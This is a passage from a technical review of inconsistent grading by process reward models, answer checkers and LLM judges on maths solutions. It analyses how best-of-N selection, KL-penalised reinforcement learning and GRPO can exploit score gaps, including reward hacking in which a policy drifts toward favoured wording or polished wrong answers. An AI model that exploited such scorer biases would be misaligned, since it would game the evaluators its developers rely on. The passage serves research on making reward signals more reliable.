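The figures for swapped problems are unreliable because the paper's text contradicts its table. According to the text, Skywork reliably penalizes a swapped problem, with score changes peaking at about −0.8, while Qwen's scores mostly stay high. In the table, Qwen's score falls further than Skywork's. The table gives Skywork a mean change of −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most about 15% of its scores could have fallen by 0.8 or more (by Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution). Skywork's entries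 for swapped and removed problems are also identical, which might be a copying error.

The results for inserted assumptions contain a smaller discrepancy. According to one figure caption, Qwen misses these assumptions, but in the table its scores fall by a large amount on average. The main text describes one cluster of scores that fell by 1 and another that barely changed, which would fit the table if the first cluster contained roughly three quarters of the solutions.

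Xu and colleagues ran similar tests on Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, using the last step's score. Removing the problem changed the scores least, swapping it changed them moderately, and altering its numbers changed them most. These results fit the table in PRM-BiasBench better than they fit that paper's text, although Xu and colleagues tested a smaller model.

They also measured the effect on best-of-N selection. The table gives the percentage of right answers, averaged over four problem sets.

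| PRM | No selection | Problem included | Problem removed | Problem swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork 1.5B, N = 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B, N = 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| RLHFlow 8B, N = 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Selection with the larger Skywork model gained 3.0 points over no selection, and 2.8 points when the model was not given the problem. When it was given the wrong problem, almost all of the gain disappeared. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check for consistency more than they understand the question. The results support the narrower claim that PRMs seldom need the problem to rank solutions, but do respond when the problem they are given doesn't match the solution.

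Zhang and colleagues gave PRMs a harder test, which was to find the flawed step in solutions that still reach the right answer. Averaged over four problem sets, Qwen found it in 53.9% of solutions, Skywork in 27.8% and Math-Shepherd in 13.9%. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) traces this leniency partly to the training data, in which correct steps can outnumber wrong ones even within wrong solutions. A lenient PRM will look consistent on correct solutions because it gives nearly everything a high score.

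Confident wording does not seem to make errors harder to detect. On *PRMBench*, Qwen scored 78.5 at detecting false statements made with high confidence and 71.8 at detecting ordinary false statements. Math-Shepherd scored 47.7 and 49.4, near chance on both.

### Completion-based labels and different methods

None of these edits changes the solution method, but the way developers label training steps gives a reason to expect unequal scores for different methods. Monte Carlo labels come from a language model's attempts to finish the solution, so they depend on what that model is good at as well as on whether the step is correct.

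Suppose both solutions start with a correct step, but the completing model succeeds 90% of the time after the first step of Solution A, which uses pairing, and only 50% of the time after the first step of Solution B, because the model often misapplies the formula. A soft label, which is the share of successful completions, would be about 0.9 for A's first step and 0.5 for B's. A PRM trained on many such labels would learn to give pairing higher scores.

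Hard labels reduce this problem. Zhang and colleagues label a step correct if any of eight completions succeeds. If each completion succeeds independently with probability p, the step is labeled correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸.

| Success rate p | Expected soft label | Chance of the hard label "correct" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.90 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 99.6% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 57% |
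| 5% | 0.05 | 34% |

With hard labels, A and B would almost always get the same label. A bias remains against methods that the completing model can rarely finish, such as an unusual approach to a difficult problem. Zhang and colleagues reduced it further by having a judge also check the steps, and keeping only solutions for which the judge and the completions located the error in the same place. About 40% of the data passed this filter in their first experiment.

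Some evidence suggests that the choice of completing model matters. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) had a Qwen model and a Llama model label the steps of 1,000 solutions by completion. The two models gave the same label to 79% of the steps and agreed less on longer solutions. Some of this disagreement must be sampling noise, since the same model would not always give a step the same label from two sets of eight completions. Labelling the steps twice with one model would have shown how much.

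They also trained two PRMs on the same solutions, one with labels from the Qwen model's completions and the other with labels from a judge. In best-of-64 selection on MATH-500, switching to the judge's labels raised accuracy from 76.0% to 78.6% for solutions written by the Qwen model, and from 43.6% to 51.8% for those written by the Llama model. The larger gain for the Llama model is consistent with the completion labels having favoured the Qwen model's way of solving problems. But the evidence is only suggestive, because the Llama model also had more room to improve.

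*PRMBench* comes closest to directly testing PRMs on different solution methods. It includes 165 cases in which a PRM scores an alternative correct solution to a problem. Qwen scored 99.7, Skywork 93.2 and Math-Shepherd 86.1. These figures measure how readily each PRM rates correct steps as correct, not whether it gives two methods the same score. One of RLHFlow's PRMs scored 99.8 on these cases, yet it identified only 13.0% of wrong steps across the benchmark.

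PRMs are much worse at recognizing a solution as correct when it contains a mistake and then fixes it. Yang and colleagues compared PRMs on two sets of solutions with right final answers, one without errors and one with corrected errors. The share of solutions recognized as correct fell from 98% to 88% for Qwen, from 93% to 59% for Skywork, and from 79% to 27% for Math-Shepherd. The two sets contain different solutions, and a low score for the mistaken step itself is fair. But reasoning models often correct their own mistakes as they write, and a PRM that rejects these solutions will tend to select candidates with fewer visible corrections, whether or not their answers are right.

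## Graders that compare a solution with a reference

PRMs and most outcome reward models take only the problem and the solution as input. Other graders also receive a known final answer, a model solution or a marking scheme. This reference material usually makes grading more accurate, but it also makes solutions that resemble the reference easier to credit than equally good ones that do not.

### Matching 1/2 with 0.5

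Suppose a problem's reference answer is 1/2 and a correct solution ends with "so the probability is 0.5." An answer checker might extract "0.5", or "0.5." with the full stop. It then normalises this text by removing spaces, dollar signs and other features that don't affect the value, and compares the result with the reference.

A character-by-character comparison does not match 1/2 with 0.5 unless the normalisation stage has a rule for turning fractions into decimals. A numerical comparison converts both answers to 0.5 and accepts the match. A symbolic comparison uses an algebra program to test whether 1/2 − 0.5 simplifies to zero. Algebra programs sometimes fail to read an expression or run out of time, so some checkers try the simpler methods first.

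A failure at any stage turns a 1 into a 0, so ΔR is −1, the largest change possible.

### Xin's audit of four checkers

Xin measured how often checkers reject a correct answer because of its form. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their value and tested whether four checker configurations accepted each rewrite as equal to the original. Rejecting one of these rewrites is always an error, so the pairs did not need the human review that the edited solutions in EST-PRM received. In total, the audit used 43 kinds of rewrite, including some that deliberately made the answer wrong, and collected 307,420 verdicts.

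Two of the configurations are for Math-Verify, a widely used library from Hugging Face. One reads LaTeX, the default, and the other reads plain expressions. The third is a string normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project. The fourth is a cascade that tries an exact match, then a numerical comparison, then a symbolic one.

| Configuration | Accepted, formats within its scope | Accepted, all formats |
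| --- | --- | --- |
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 87% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 80% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 42% |

Xin scored each configuration only on the formats within its intended scope. This is fair to the programmers, but the published scores, which range from 53.8% to 95.2%, are therefore based on somewhat different rewrites. The last column adds the remaining formats, for which Xin gives separate rejection rates. With these included, the string normaliser no longer leads, because it rejects every set and every unreduced fraction.

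The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. The LaTeX configuration was usually right when they disagreed, but on about 6% of all rewrites only the plain-expression configuration was right. Accepting an answer whenever either configuration accepts it would raise the acceptance rate from the LaTeX configuration's 80% to about 86%.

The string normaliser rejected 25.4% of rewrites that converted between fractions and decimals, such as 1/2 and 0.5, and plain-expression Math-Verify rejected 19.1%. Judging from Xin's totals, the LaTeX configuration rejected almost none. Results varied even more for unreduced fractions, such as 2/4 for 1/2. LaTeX Math-Verify accepted all of them, the plain-expression configuration and the string normaliser rejected all of them, and the cascade crashed or timed out without a verdict.

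All of the cascade's failures on equivalent answers were of this kind. It returned a verdict on 87.3% of the rewrites and was right every time. A crash and a wrong rejection need different fixes, but they would have the same effect in a training run that gives unreadable answers a score of 0.

Spacing and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of LaTeX Math-Verify's rejections. This configuration accepted the LaTeX code for 1/2 but rejected the same code followed by a full stop or a line break. The share is high partly because half of the rewrites in the test concerned spacing or punctuation. But the failure rate was also higher for those rewrites, at 37.2% compared with about 3% for the others.

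Xin doesn't estimate how often language models write answers in these forms. A checker that mishandles a final full stop does no harm if an earlier stage always removes it. But extraction varies a lot. When the answer was still inside its LaTeX box, the LaTeX configuration accepted 75.1% of the answers, the plain-expression one 8.0% and the string normaliser none. Xin treats these differences as design choices, not errors, because some checkers leave extraction to another program.

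About 2,000 of the reference answers were synthetic, since sets and intervals are rare in existing datasets. Without the synthetic answers, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%. Xin says the order of the checkers is unchanged, but in these figures the cascade moves slightly ahead of the string normaliser.

Studies of real model outputs also find many wrong rejections. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% of which were correct. The most common causes of these wrong rejections were differences in language, format and notation. The survey also cites Huang and colleagues, who found that rule-based checkers recognize 86% to 93% of correct mathematical answers on average. The two results are compatible because the first is a share of rejected responses and the second is a share of correct answers.

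### Wrong answers that pass

Loosening a checker so that it accepts more forms can also make it accept wrong answers. The numerical stage of the cascade treats two numbers as equal if

|answer − reference| / |reference| ≤ 0.0001

A tolerance like this lets rounded decimals pass, such as 0.33333 for 1/3. But if the reference is 10,000, 10,001 also passes, because it is off by only 0.01%. Xin changed 1,287 answers by one and gave them to the checkers. The cascade rejected every changed answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 when it was 10,000 or more. The other three configurations rejected them all.

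In the running example, the cascade would correctly reject 211 as the sum of the integers from 1 to 20. But it would accept 20,101 as the sum from 1 to 200, although the correct sum is 20,100. Overall, the cascade accepted 16.0% of off-by-one answers, but this rate depends entirely on how many large answers the test contains. Requiring exact equality for whole numbers would prevent these errors.

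### Marking schemes that follow one solution

A judge that grades whole solutions often works from a marking scheme, which divides the marks among the steps of a model solution. The table shows an invented scheme for the running problem, based on Solution A. Solution B uses the formula n(n + 1)/2 and never mentions pairs.

| Checkpoint | Marks | A | B, literal reading | B, flexible reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
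| Each pair adds up to 21 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| There are ten pairs | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The sum is 210 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 7 | 2 | 7 |

Under the flexible reading, the formula counts as meeting the first two checkpoints. A complete and correct solution is then fairly easy to grade, since it should get full marks, but incomplete solutions are harder. A student who finds that each pair adds up to 21 and then stops gets 3 marks, but the scheme doesn't specify a mark for a student who writes down the formula and stops.

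*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) describes ProofBench, a set of 435 machine-written proofs of 145 competition problems. Experts marked each proof from 0 to 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes from the reference solutions. Experts who reviewed the schemes during development commented that partial credit typically went to progress along the official route, and not to other approaches that lead to weaker but still meaningful results.

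Their example is a problem from USEMO 2024, an American olympiad. The competition's own scheme, by Evan Chen, gives partial credit based on how strong a bound the student proves. The generated schemes give partial credit for completing steps of the official proof. The comments attribute the difference to the model's inability to anticipate other strategies without examples.

The comments do not include a count of the schemes with this fault. The experts judged about 85% of the schemes in the final dataset to be reasonable and of high quality, but a scheme can be reasonable for most solutions and still be unfair to unusual ones.

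One remedy is to include several solution routes in the scheme. In their published prompt, Ma and colleagues instruct the model to write parallel chains of checkpoints if the official solution or a student's submission allows more than one approach, and the grader counts only the best chain. The equivalent prompt in *Beyond Benchmarks* permits a second route only if the official solution contains one, and forbids the model to add its own. This restriction presumably prevents the model from inventing routes that don't work, but it leaves most alternative methods to the grader's judgement.

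Parallel chains can also be uneven. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) includes a generated marking scheme that has two chains for a geometry problem. The main chain divides its 7 marks into small steps, some worth a single mark. The alternative, a direct calculation of angles, has only two checkpoints, worth 4 and 3 marks. A student who makes a modest start therefore has clearer ways to earn a mark on the main chain.

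Another of their schemes covers only one method. The problem is to count the pairs of grid paths that never meet, and the scheme gives marks for counting all 4,900 pairs and subtracting the 3,150 that meet. A solution could instead directly count the pairs that never meet, building up the total one step of the paths at a time. It would reach the right answer, 1,750, without using 4,900 or 3,150, but would earn 1 mark out of 7 under a literal reading of the scheme.

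### Rules for crediting other methods

Qu and colleagues used schemes like these to train a small proof-writing model, with GPT-OSS-20B as the grader. If a proof uses a different but valid method, their prompt requires the grader to match the steps to the checkpoints with the same logical role and award the marks.

The prompt has two versions. The standard version includes an instruction not to deduct marks for reordered steps, different lemmas, correct shortcuts, or the omission of a step that the alternative method does not need. The strict version replaces this instruction with one to "auto-penalize" the omission of a step in the scheme.

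The strict version is hard to apply to Solution B. The formula arguably has the same logical role as the two checkpoints about pairs, so B should get full marks. But B omits both of those steps, so it should lose marks automatically.

Qu and colleagues chose the strict version because it agreed best with human marks on 438 solutions to 22 problems. They subtracted each problem's average mark from the grader's marks for its solutions, did the same with the human marks, and compared the results. The average difference was 1.21 marks for the strict version and 1.43 for the standard one. A third prompt, which demands exact adherence to the scheme, did worst at 1.57, so strictness alone can't explain the strict version's better agreement.

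The comparison doesn't separate solutions by method, so the average error can hide unfairness to unusual methods. If one solution in twenty used an unusual method and wrongly lost 3 marks, the average error would rise by only about 0.15. That is less than the 0.22 separating the strict and standard versions, so the strict version could be worse for those solutions and still have the lower average error.

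Ma and colleagues ran a similar test with three graders, each given a reference solution and a marking scheme. The flexible instructions allowed valid alternatives, while the strict ones required literal adherence. Average error is the mean distance from the experts' marks, so lower is better. Rank agreement measures how well a grader orders the proofs of each problem, so higher is better.

| Grader | Average error, flexible | Average error, strict | Rank agreement, flexible | Rank agreement, strict |
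| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 0.964 | 1.095 | 0.502 | 0.457 |
| o4-mini | 1.367 | 1.266 | 0.476 | 0.443 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.342 | 1.231 | 0.529 | 0.475 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the strongest grader can apply a scheme flexibly, while the weaker ones need stricter instructions. But leniency could also explain the result. Under flexible instructions, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave marks that were too high on average, and strict instructions lowered them. This would reduce the average error even if the graders judged individual proofs no better. Higher rank agreement under flexible instructions for all three graders supports this explanation, though each problem had only three proofs to rank. Best-of-N selection depends more on good ranking than on accurate marks, so flexible instructions may be the better choice there.

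The marks also depend on which scheme the grader receives. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a second set of schemes with the same prompt, o3's average error on the same proofs rose from 0.964 to 1.156. The experts had worked from the original schemes, which may have led them to favour the routes in those schemes. If so, comparing a grader's marks with theirs can't fully reveal a bias towards the official route, because the experts share some of that bias.

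Removing the reference would be a poor solution, because with neither a scheme nor a model solution, o3's average error was 1.680 and its marks were 0.924 too high on average. Formal proof checkers don't need a model solution, but they can't check proofs written in ordinary prose. The scheme seems to provide most of the benefit. With a scheme alone, o3's average error was 1.069, compared with 1.330 with a model solution alone. For the grader that Qu and colleagues chose, adding a model solution to the scheme slightly increased the error, from 1.19 to 1.26.

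A grader can also give a proof too many marks because it resembles the marking scheme. Ma and colleagues examined 50 proofs on which their best grader had disagreed substantially with the experts. Some of the proofs it scored too highly had sections and lemmas that closely matched the scheme, but their central claim was false.

In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) try to match the reference to the solution being graded. They collected many correct solutions to each problem from an online forum. A language model groups these by similarity, picks the group closest to the solution, and writes a marking scheme from that group. The researchers argue that a grader who can solve the problem one way may still be unable to judge partial progress along another. They report that the whole procedure agrees better with human marks than a single prompt without references, but this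 comparison does not isolate the effect of matching the method. The procedure also helps little when a solution uses a method that nobody has posted.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, marked each calculus quiz at UC Irvine twice using a single set of reference solutions, once with a fixed rubric to check for the steps of standard solutions and once with a flexible rubric that allowed credit for uncommon but valid approaches. The student received the higher mark. On the more difficult quizzes, this mark was closer on average to the teaching assistants' marks than the mark from either rubric alone.

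The rule protects students who use unusual methods from the fixed rubric. However, taking the higher of two marks never lowers anyone's mark, so it would also improve agreement if both rubrics were too harsh. Yu and colleagues also noticed a more direct inconsistency. The grader sometimes deducted marks for disorganized or unusual presentation even after recognizing the solution as valid.

### Student solutions and machine-written solutions

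Language models are usually trained and tested on machine-written solutions, so they may grade students' work less well. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 224 exam solutions by high-school students, 16 for each of 14 problems, and another 224 solutions to the same problems by language models prompted to write as students. Experts marked both sets, and four language-model judges then marked them using a reference solution and a marking scheme.

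| Judge | Squared error, students | Squared error, machines | Off by 2 or more marks, students | Off by 2 or more marks, machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.96 | 1.24 | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.28 | 2.55 | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 2.67 | 1.42 | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.57 | 7.12 | 48.7% | 43.4% |

All four judges did worse on the students' solutions, although the gap was small for DeepSeek-V3.2. Vague marking schemes can't explain errors of this size, because when a second person marked 50 of the student solutions, the mean squared difference from the original marks was only 0.18.

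Mao and colleagues suggest that the judges may have an "in-group bias" towards machine-written text. The comparison can't establish this, because the two sets contain different solutions with different mistakes. A judge could give the same mark to every pair of equivalent solutions and still produce a gap like the one in the table.

For example, suppose a judge is always 2 marks too generous when someone carries an early mistake through the rest of a calculation, whatever the wording. If students make such mistakes more often than language models do, the judge will have a larger squared error on student solutions. But ΔR will be zero whenever someone rewords a solution. Squared error also ignores direction, so it doesn't show which group the judge favours. Another difference is that the students wrote by hand, so software had to transcribe their solutions before the judges could read them.

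Mao and colleagues came closer to a matched comparison when they tested the effect of writing style. They took 72 solutions that Gemini 3 Pro had misjudged by at least 2 marks and had them rewritten in a standard format with the same logic. Gemini was still off by at least 2 marks on 88.9% of them, so untidy presentation probably explains few of these errors. The improvement in the other 11.1% may be partly due to chance, because some extreme errors would shrink if Gemini marked the same text again.

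The style test still doesn't measure consistency, because the result depends on whether the error stayed large, not on how far the mark moved. If a solution deserves 2 marks and the judge's mark falls from 11 to 5 after rewriting, the error is still large, but ΔR is −6. The test also leaves out solutions that the judge had marked accurately, and rewriting could have made those marks less accurate.

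RealMath-Eval also provides some indirect evidence about alternative methods. Mao and colleagues classified the causes of 64 large errors Gemini 3 Pro made in grading student solutions. They attributed 26 to how heavily a mistake should count, 20 to gaps in the logic, and 18 to missing steps or unusual formatting. These counts add up to 64, so it appears that no errors fell into their fourth category, valid methods outside the marking scheme.

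In one case they describe, an expert gave 1 mark out of 14 to a fragmentary argument about a sequence, while Gemini 3 Pro gave it 7 and described it as a valid alternative method. Flexible grading carries this risk because a judge that looks for merit in unfamiliar approaches may give them too much credit.

Judges may still have trouble with alternative methods. The 14 school problems may not allow many of them, and the experts used the same marking schemes as the judge. If an expert and the judge both undermarked a valid method, their marks would agree and the solution would not appear among the errors.

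### Testing two correct methods directly

No published study appears to have graded two correct solutions that use different methods against the same reference and reported the difference in marks. The evidence that graders undervalue alternative methods consists mainly of expert comments, prompts written to prevent the problem, and comparisons of average accuracy. PRMBench's 165 alternative solutions are closer to a direct test, but they are used to test PRMs, which don't use a reference.

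A single pair of marks would not settle the question. If Solution A gets 7 and Solution B gets 5 under a scheme based on A, the reason could be that B explains less. Marking both again under a scheme based on B would separate the two explanations. Let M(A, a) be the mark for A under the scheme based on A, M(A, b) the mark for A under the scheme based on B, and so on. Suppose that a solution gains m marks when the scheme follows its method. Then

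[M(A, a) − M(B, a)] − [M(A, b) − M(B, b)] = 2m

Differences in quality between the solutions cancel, and so do differences in strictness between the schemes. If A gets 6 and B gets 7 under the second scheme, the left side is 2 − (−1) = 3, so resembling the scheme adds 1.5 marks.

The formula assumes that the maximum mark doesn't cut off part of the gain, which is a problem for complete solutions that already deserve 7. Incomplete solutions would avoid this, and the two solutions in a pair would not need to deserve equal marks, because their difference in quality cancels in the formula. The forum solutions that Mahdavi and colleagues collected and sorted by approach could supply many of the pairs.

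## How a policy can exploit unequal scores for equivalent solutions

A reward model that scores Solution A above its rewording A1 has made a mistake, but a user who receives A instead of A1 loses nothing. Whether the mistake matters depends on how a selection or training procedure uses the gap between the two scores.

### Best-of-N favours lucky wording

Suppose a language model writes 64 correct solutions to the running problem, and the scorer gives each one 0.80 plus or minus an amount that depends only on the wording. Suppose also that these amounts are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest-scoring solution will then score about 0.92 on average, or about 2.34 standard deviations above 0.80, although it is no more correct than the other 63.

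*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. The excess grows slowly, from 1.03 standard deviations at N = 4 to about 3.4 at N = 1,860, but *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) shows that it has no upper limit when the errors are normally distributed.

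The excess becomes harmful when some of the candidates are wrong. Suppose correct solutions score 0.20 higher than wrong ones on average, and only 4 of the 64 are correct. Wording raises the score of the highest-scoring wrong solution by about 2.32 standard deviations on average, but that of the highest-scoring correct one by only 1.03. The two therefore score the same on average once the standard deviation reaches about 0.155. If only one solution is correct, 0.086 is enough. Inconsistent scoring therefore does the most harm on hard problems, where selection would otherwise help most.

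Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyse a similar model, in which a score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z. If both are normally distributed, each extra point of score brings on average this much extra quality:

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Among equivalent solutions Var(X) is zero, so selection gains nothing. Otherwise the fraction is positive, and selecting harder always helps at least a little.

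Their experiments turned out worse than this. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they used a small model to select from more answers, the large model's score for the selected answer first rose and then fell. Independent normal noise can't cause a fall, so some of the small models' errors must have been of another kind, such as rewarding features that become harmful in excess. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true quality of the selected answer changes direction at most once as N grows.

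### A penalty for drifting limits the shift

Best-of-N only chooses among solutions that the policy already writes, whereas reinforcement learning changes how often it writes them. Under the training objective introduced earlier, with its penalty β for drifting from the reference model π_ref, the best policy π for a single problem maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

over all solutions y, with probabilities that add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this by setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

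r(y) − β (ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

The constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for π(y) gives the best policy under the penalty:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

The constants cancel when we compare two solutions:

π*(A) / π*(A1) = (π_ref(A) / π_ref(A1)) · exp((r(A) − r(A1)) / β)

If A scores 0.1 higher than A1 and β is 0.05, the odds of A over A1 grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A policy that used to write the two equally often would now write A in 88% of those cases. With β at 0.01, the factor is about 22,000, and the policy would almost never write A1. If the two scores are equal, the odds stay the same for any β.

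A different penalty reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses the forward KL divergence, which swaps the roles of the two policies and so penalises the trained policy more for abandoning something the reference model often writes. In the example with β at 0.05, solving the paper's equations gives A a share of 81% instead of 88%. The paper also proves that one strategy can still receive almost all the probability if the score gap is large enough relative to β.

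The penalty also does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, true quality depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the penalty. The penalty therefore worked much like stopping training early, although they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

### GRPO enlarges small differences

Many developers now train mathematical models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each problem, the policy writes a group of solutions, and the scorer rates them. The algorithm then standardises each score within the group:

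advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

It makes solutions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose a group consists of the four correct solutions from the running example, with scores between 0.90 and 0.93. The last column shows what happens if the policy also writes W.

| Solution | Score | Advantage, correct solutions only | Advantage, with W in the group |
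| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | 0.90 | −1.34 | 0.45 |
| A2 | 0.91 | −0.45 | 0.48 |
| A1 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| A | 0.93 | 1.34 | 0.55 |
| W | 0.20 | – | −2.00 |

When every solution in the group is correct, only style and method determine the update. Training pushes the policy away from B as it would from an incorrect solution. The advantages would be the same if the scores were 0.900, 0.901, 0.902 and 0.903, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. When the group also includes W, its error has the largest effect on the advantages, and the four correct solutions get similar ones.

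Small preferences therefore matter most in groups whose solutions are all correct or all incorrect. An answer checker produces no update for such groups, because all the scores are equal. *PAPO* (2026) reports that the share of training samples with zero advantage under a 0-or-1 reward rose from about 40% to 69% during the training of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. If a reward model with slight preferences had scored those groups, each would have produced a full-sized update.

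Groups in which every solution is wrong are probably more dangerous, because the update has no correct solution to favour. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses a similar case in agents that receive a small extra reward on top of the one for success or failure. When every attempt fails, standardising makes differences in the small reward count as much as differences between success and failure normally would.

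Normalization also weakens the penalty for drifting from the reference model. *DeepSeekMath* set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.04. A raw score gap of 0.01 is a quarter of β, but in the group of four, normalization turns it into an advantage gap of 0.89, which is more than 20 times β.

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this effect an "illusory advantage". They trained image generators against reward models that gave similar images nearly equal scores. In one run, the scores rose steadily and the images came out unnaturally dark. They propose instead comparing the images in pairs and using each image's win rate as its reward. This should help if the close comparisons go either way at random, but not if the scorer has a consistent preference. In the group of four, a scorer that always preferred A to A1, A1 to A2 and A2 to B would give win rates of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Standardising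 these gives exactly the advantages in the table.

Leaving out the division is simpler. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) recommends this because the division gives some problems more weight than others. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), leaving it out raised a chat model's win rate on one benchmark from 48.7% to 52.6% when a learned reward model provided the scores. Leaving it out had little effect in mathematics, where an answer checker provided the scores, which fits the idea that the damage comes from small differences between scores. However, *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* cites work that found the division useful on reasoning benchmarks.

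### Drift among correct solutions

A policy that switches from writing A1 to writing A solves as many problems as before. So does one that switches from B to A, as long as it can carry out both methods equally well. Either switch raises the score without improving the mathematics or lowering accuracy.

Such drift is also weak evidence that the scorer is inconsistent, because a policy can settle on one method even when all correct solutions score the same. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models GRPO without a penalty as competition between groups of similar solutions. Among correct solutions, a method's share grows if it is larger than the sum of the squared shares of all methods. If three methods start with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, this threshold is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. The first method grows and the other two shrink, until only the first remains.

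Losing variety can still hurt the policy later. Pairing works for the sum of the integers from 1 to 20 because every pair has the same total, but it fails for the sum of their squares, so a policy that has stopped using formulas may do worse on that problem. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small β makes the policy lose more variety. A neural network can't exactly match the ideal distribution over all correct solutions, and when the penalty is weak, it can easily score well by concentrating on a few of them.

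### When the favoured style costs accuracy

Unequal scores can cause more direct harm when the bonus for a style exceeds the penalty for an error. Suppose a scorer gives plain correct solutions 0.80 and plain wrong ones 0.70, and adds 0.15 for polished writing. A polished wrong solution then scores 0.85, more than a plain correct one. In best-of-N selection, the user gets a wrong answer whenever the candidates include a polished wrong solution but no polished correct one.

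In training, the policy could score higher, at 0.95, by writing solutions that are both polished and correct. Whether it learns to do so depends on how often polish and correctness occur together. The table applies the penalty formula to an invented policy whose solutions are initially correct 30% of the time and polished 10% of the time, and shows its final accuracy for three values of β.

| Polished solutions at the start | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 | β = 0.01 |
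| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% correct, like the rest | 76% | 98% | over 99% |
| 10% correct | 60% | 94% | over 99% |
| Never correct | 46% | 20% | 2% |

The first row would be the same without a bonus for polish. The policy becomes more polished and more accurate, and neither change hinders the other. In the second row, polish comes with some errors, but a weaker penalty lets the policy find the polished correct solutions. In the last row, the policy can't write polished correct solutions, so its highest-scoring outputs are wrong, and a weaker penalty only makes it produce more of them.

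These figures show where ideal training would end. A real training run might stop earlier, and polish may be easier to learn than mathematics.

### Random errors and learnable errors

A score can be divided into three parts:

S(y) = q(y) + b(y) + e

Here q(y) is the score that solution y should receive, b(y) is a bias that depends on its text, and e is random error with an average of zero. A judge's variation between runs is part of e, while a consistent preference for A over A1 is part of b.

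Training averages over many thousands of solutions, so the chance errors in their scores largely cancel. The policy can learn to write texts with a high b, but it can't learn to produce favorable chance errors because nothing in the text predicts them. Best-of-N selection uses each score once and keeps the solution with the highest, so it favors solutions with favorable chance errors as well as those with a high b.

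A bias must also follow a pattern for a policy to learn to exploit it. If rewording "pair" as "match" raises the score on one problem and lowers it by the same amount on the next, the policy gains nothing on average from preferring either word. The mean score change therefore matters more for training than the spread, although a large spread may contain a pattern that the tester hasn't noticed.

Rad and colleagues work out the effect of chance errors for scorers that output 1 or 0. Let TPR be the share of correct solutions that pass and FPR the share of wrong solutions that pass. On average, a correct solution then earns this much more than a wrong one:

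J = TPR − FPR

If J is positive, training still favours correct solutions, but more weakly than with a perfect scorer. A scorer that passes 80% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.5, and training should take about twice as long. If J is zero, the policy learns nothing, and if J is negative, the policy gets worse. In experiments by Rad and colleagues on programming tasks, training also switched from improving the policy to worsening it at J = 0.

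In practice, chance errors can make training collapse, not just slow it down. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But a Llama model with 8 billion parameters collapsed when the rewards for only 30% of the questions were reversed. J is 0.4 at 30%, so the theory predicts that the model would learn more slowly but would not collapse.

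### An experiment with planted errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and learnable errors directly. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly, and deliberately added errors to the checker. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, and tested them on 500 new problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

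| Checker used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
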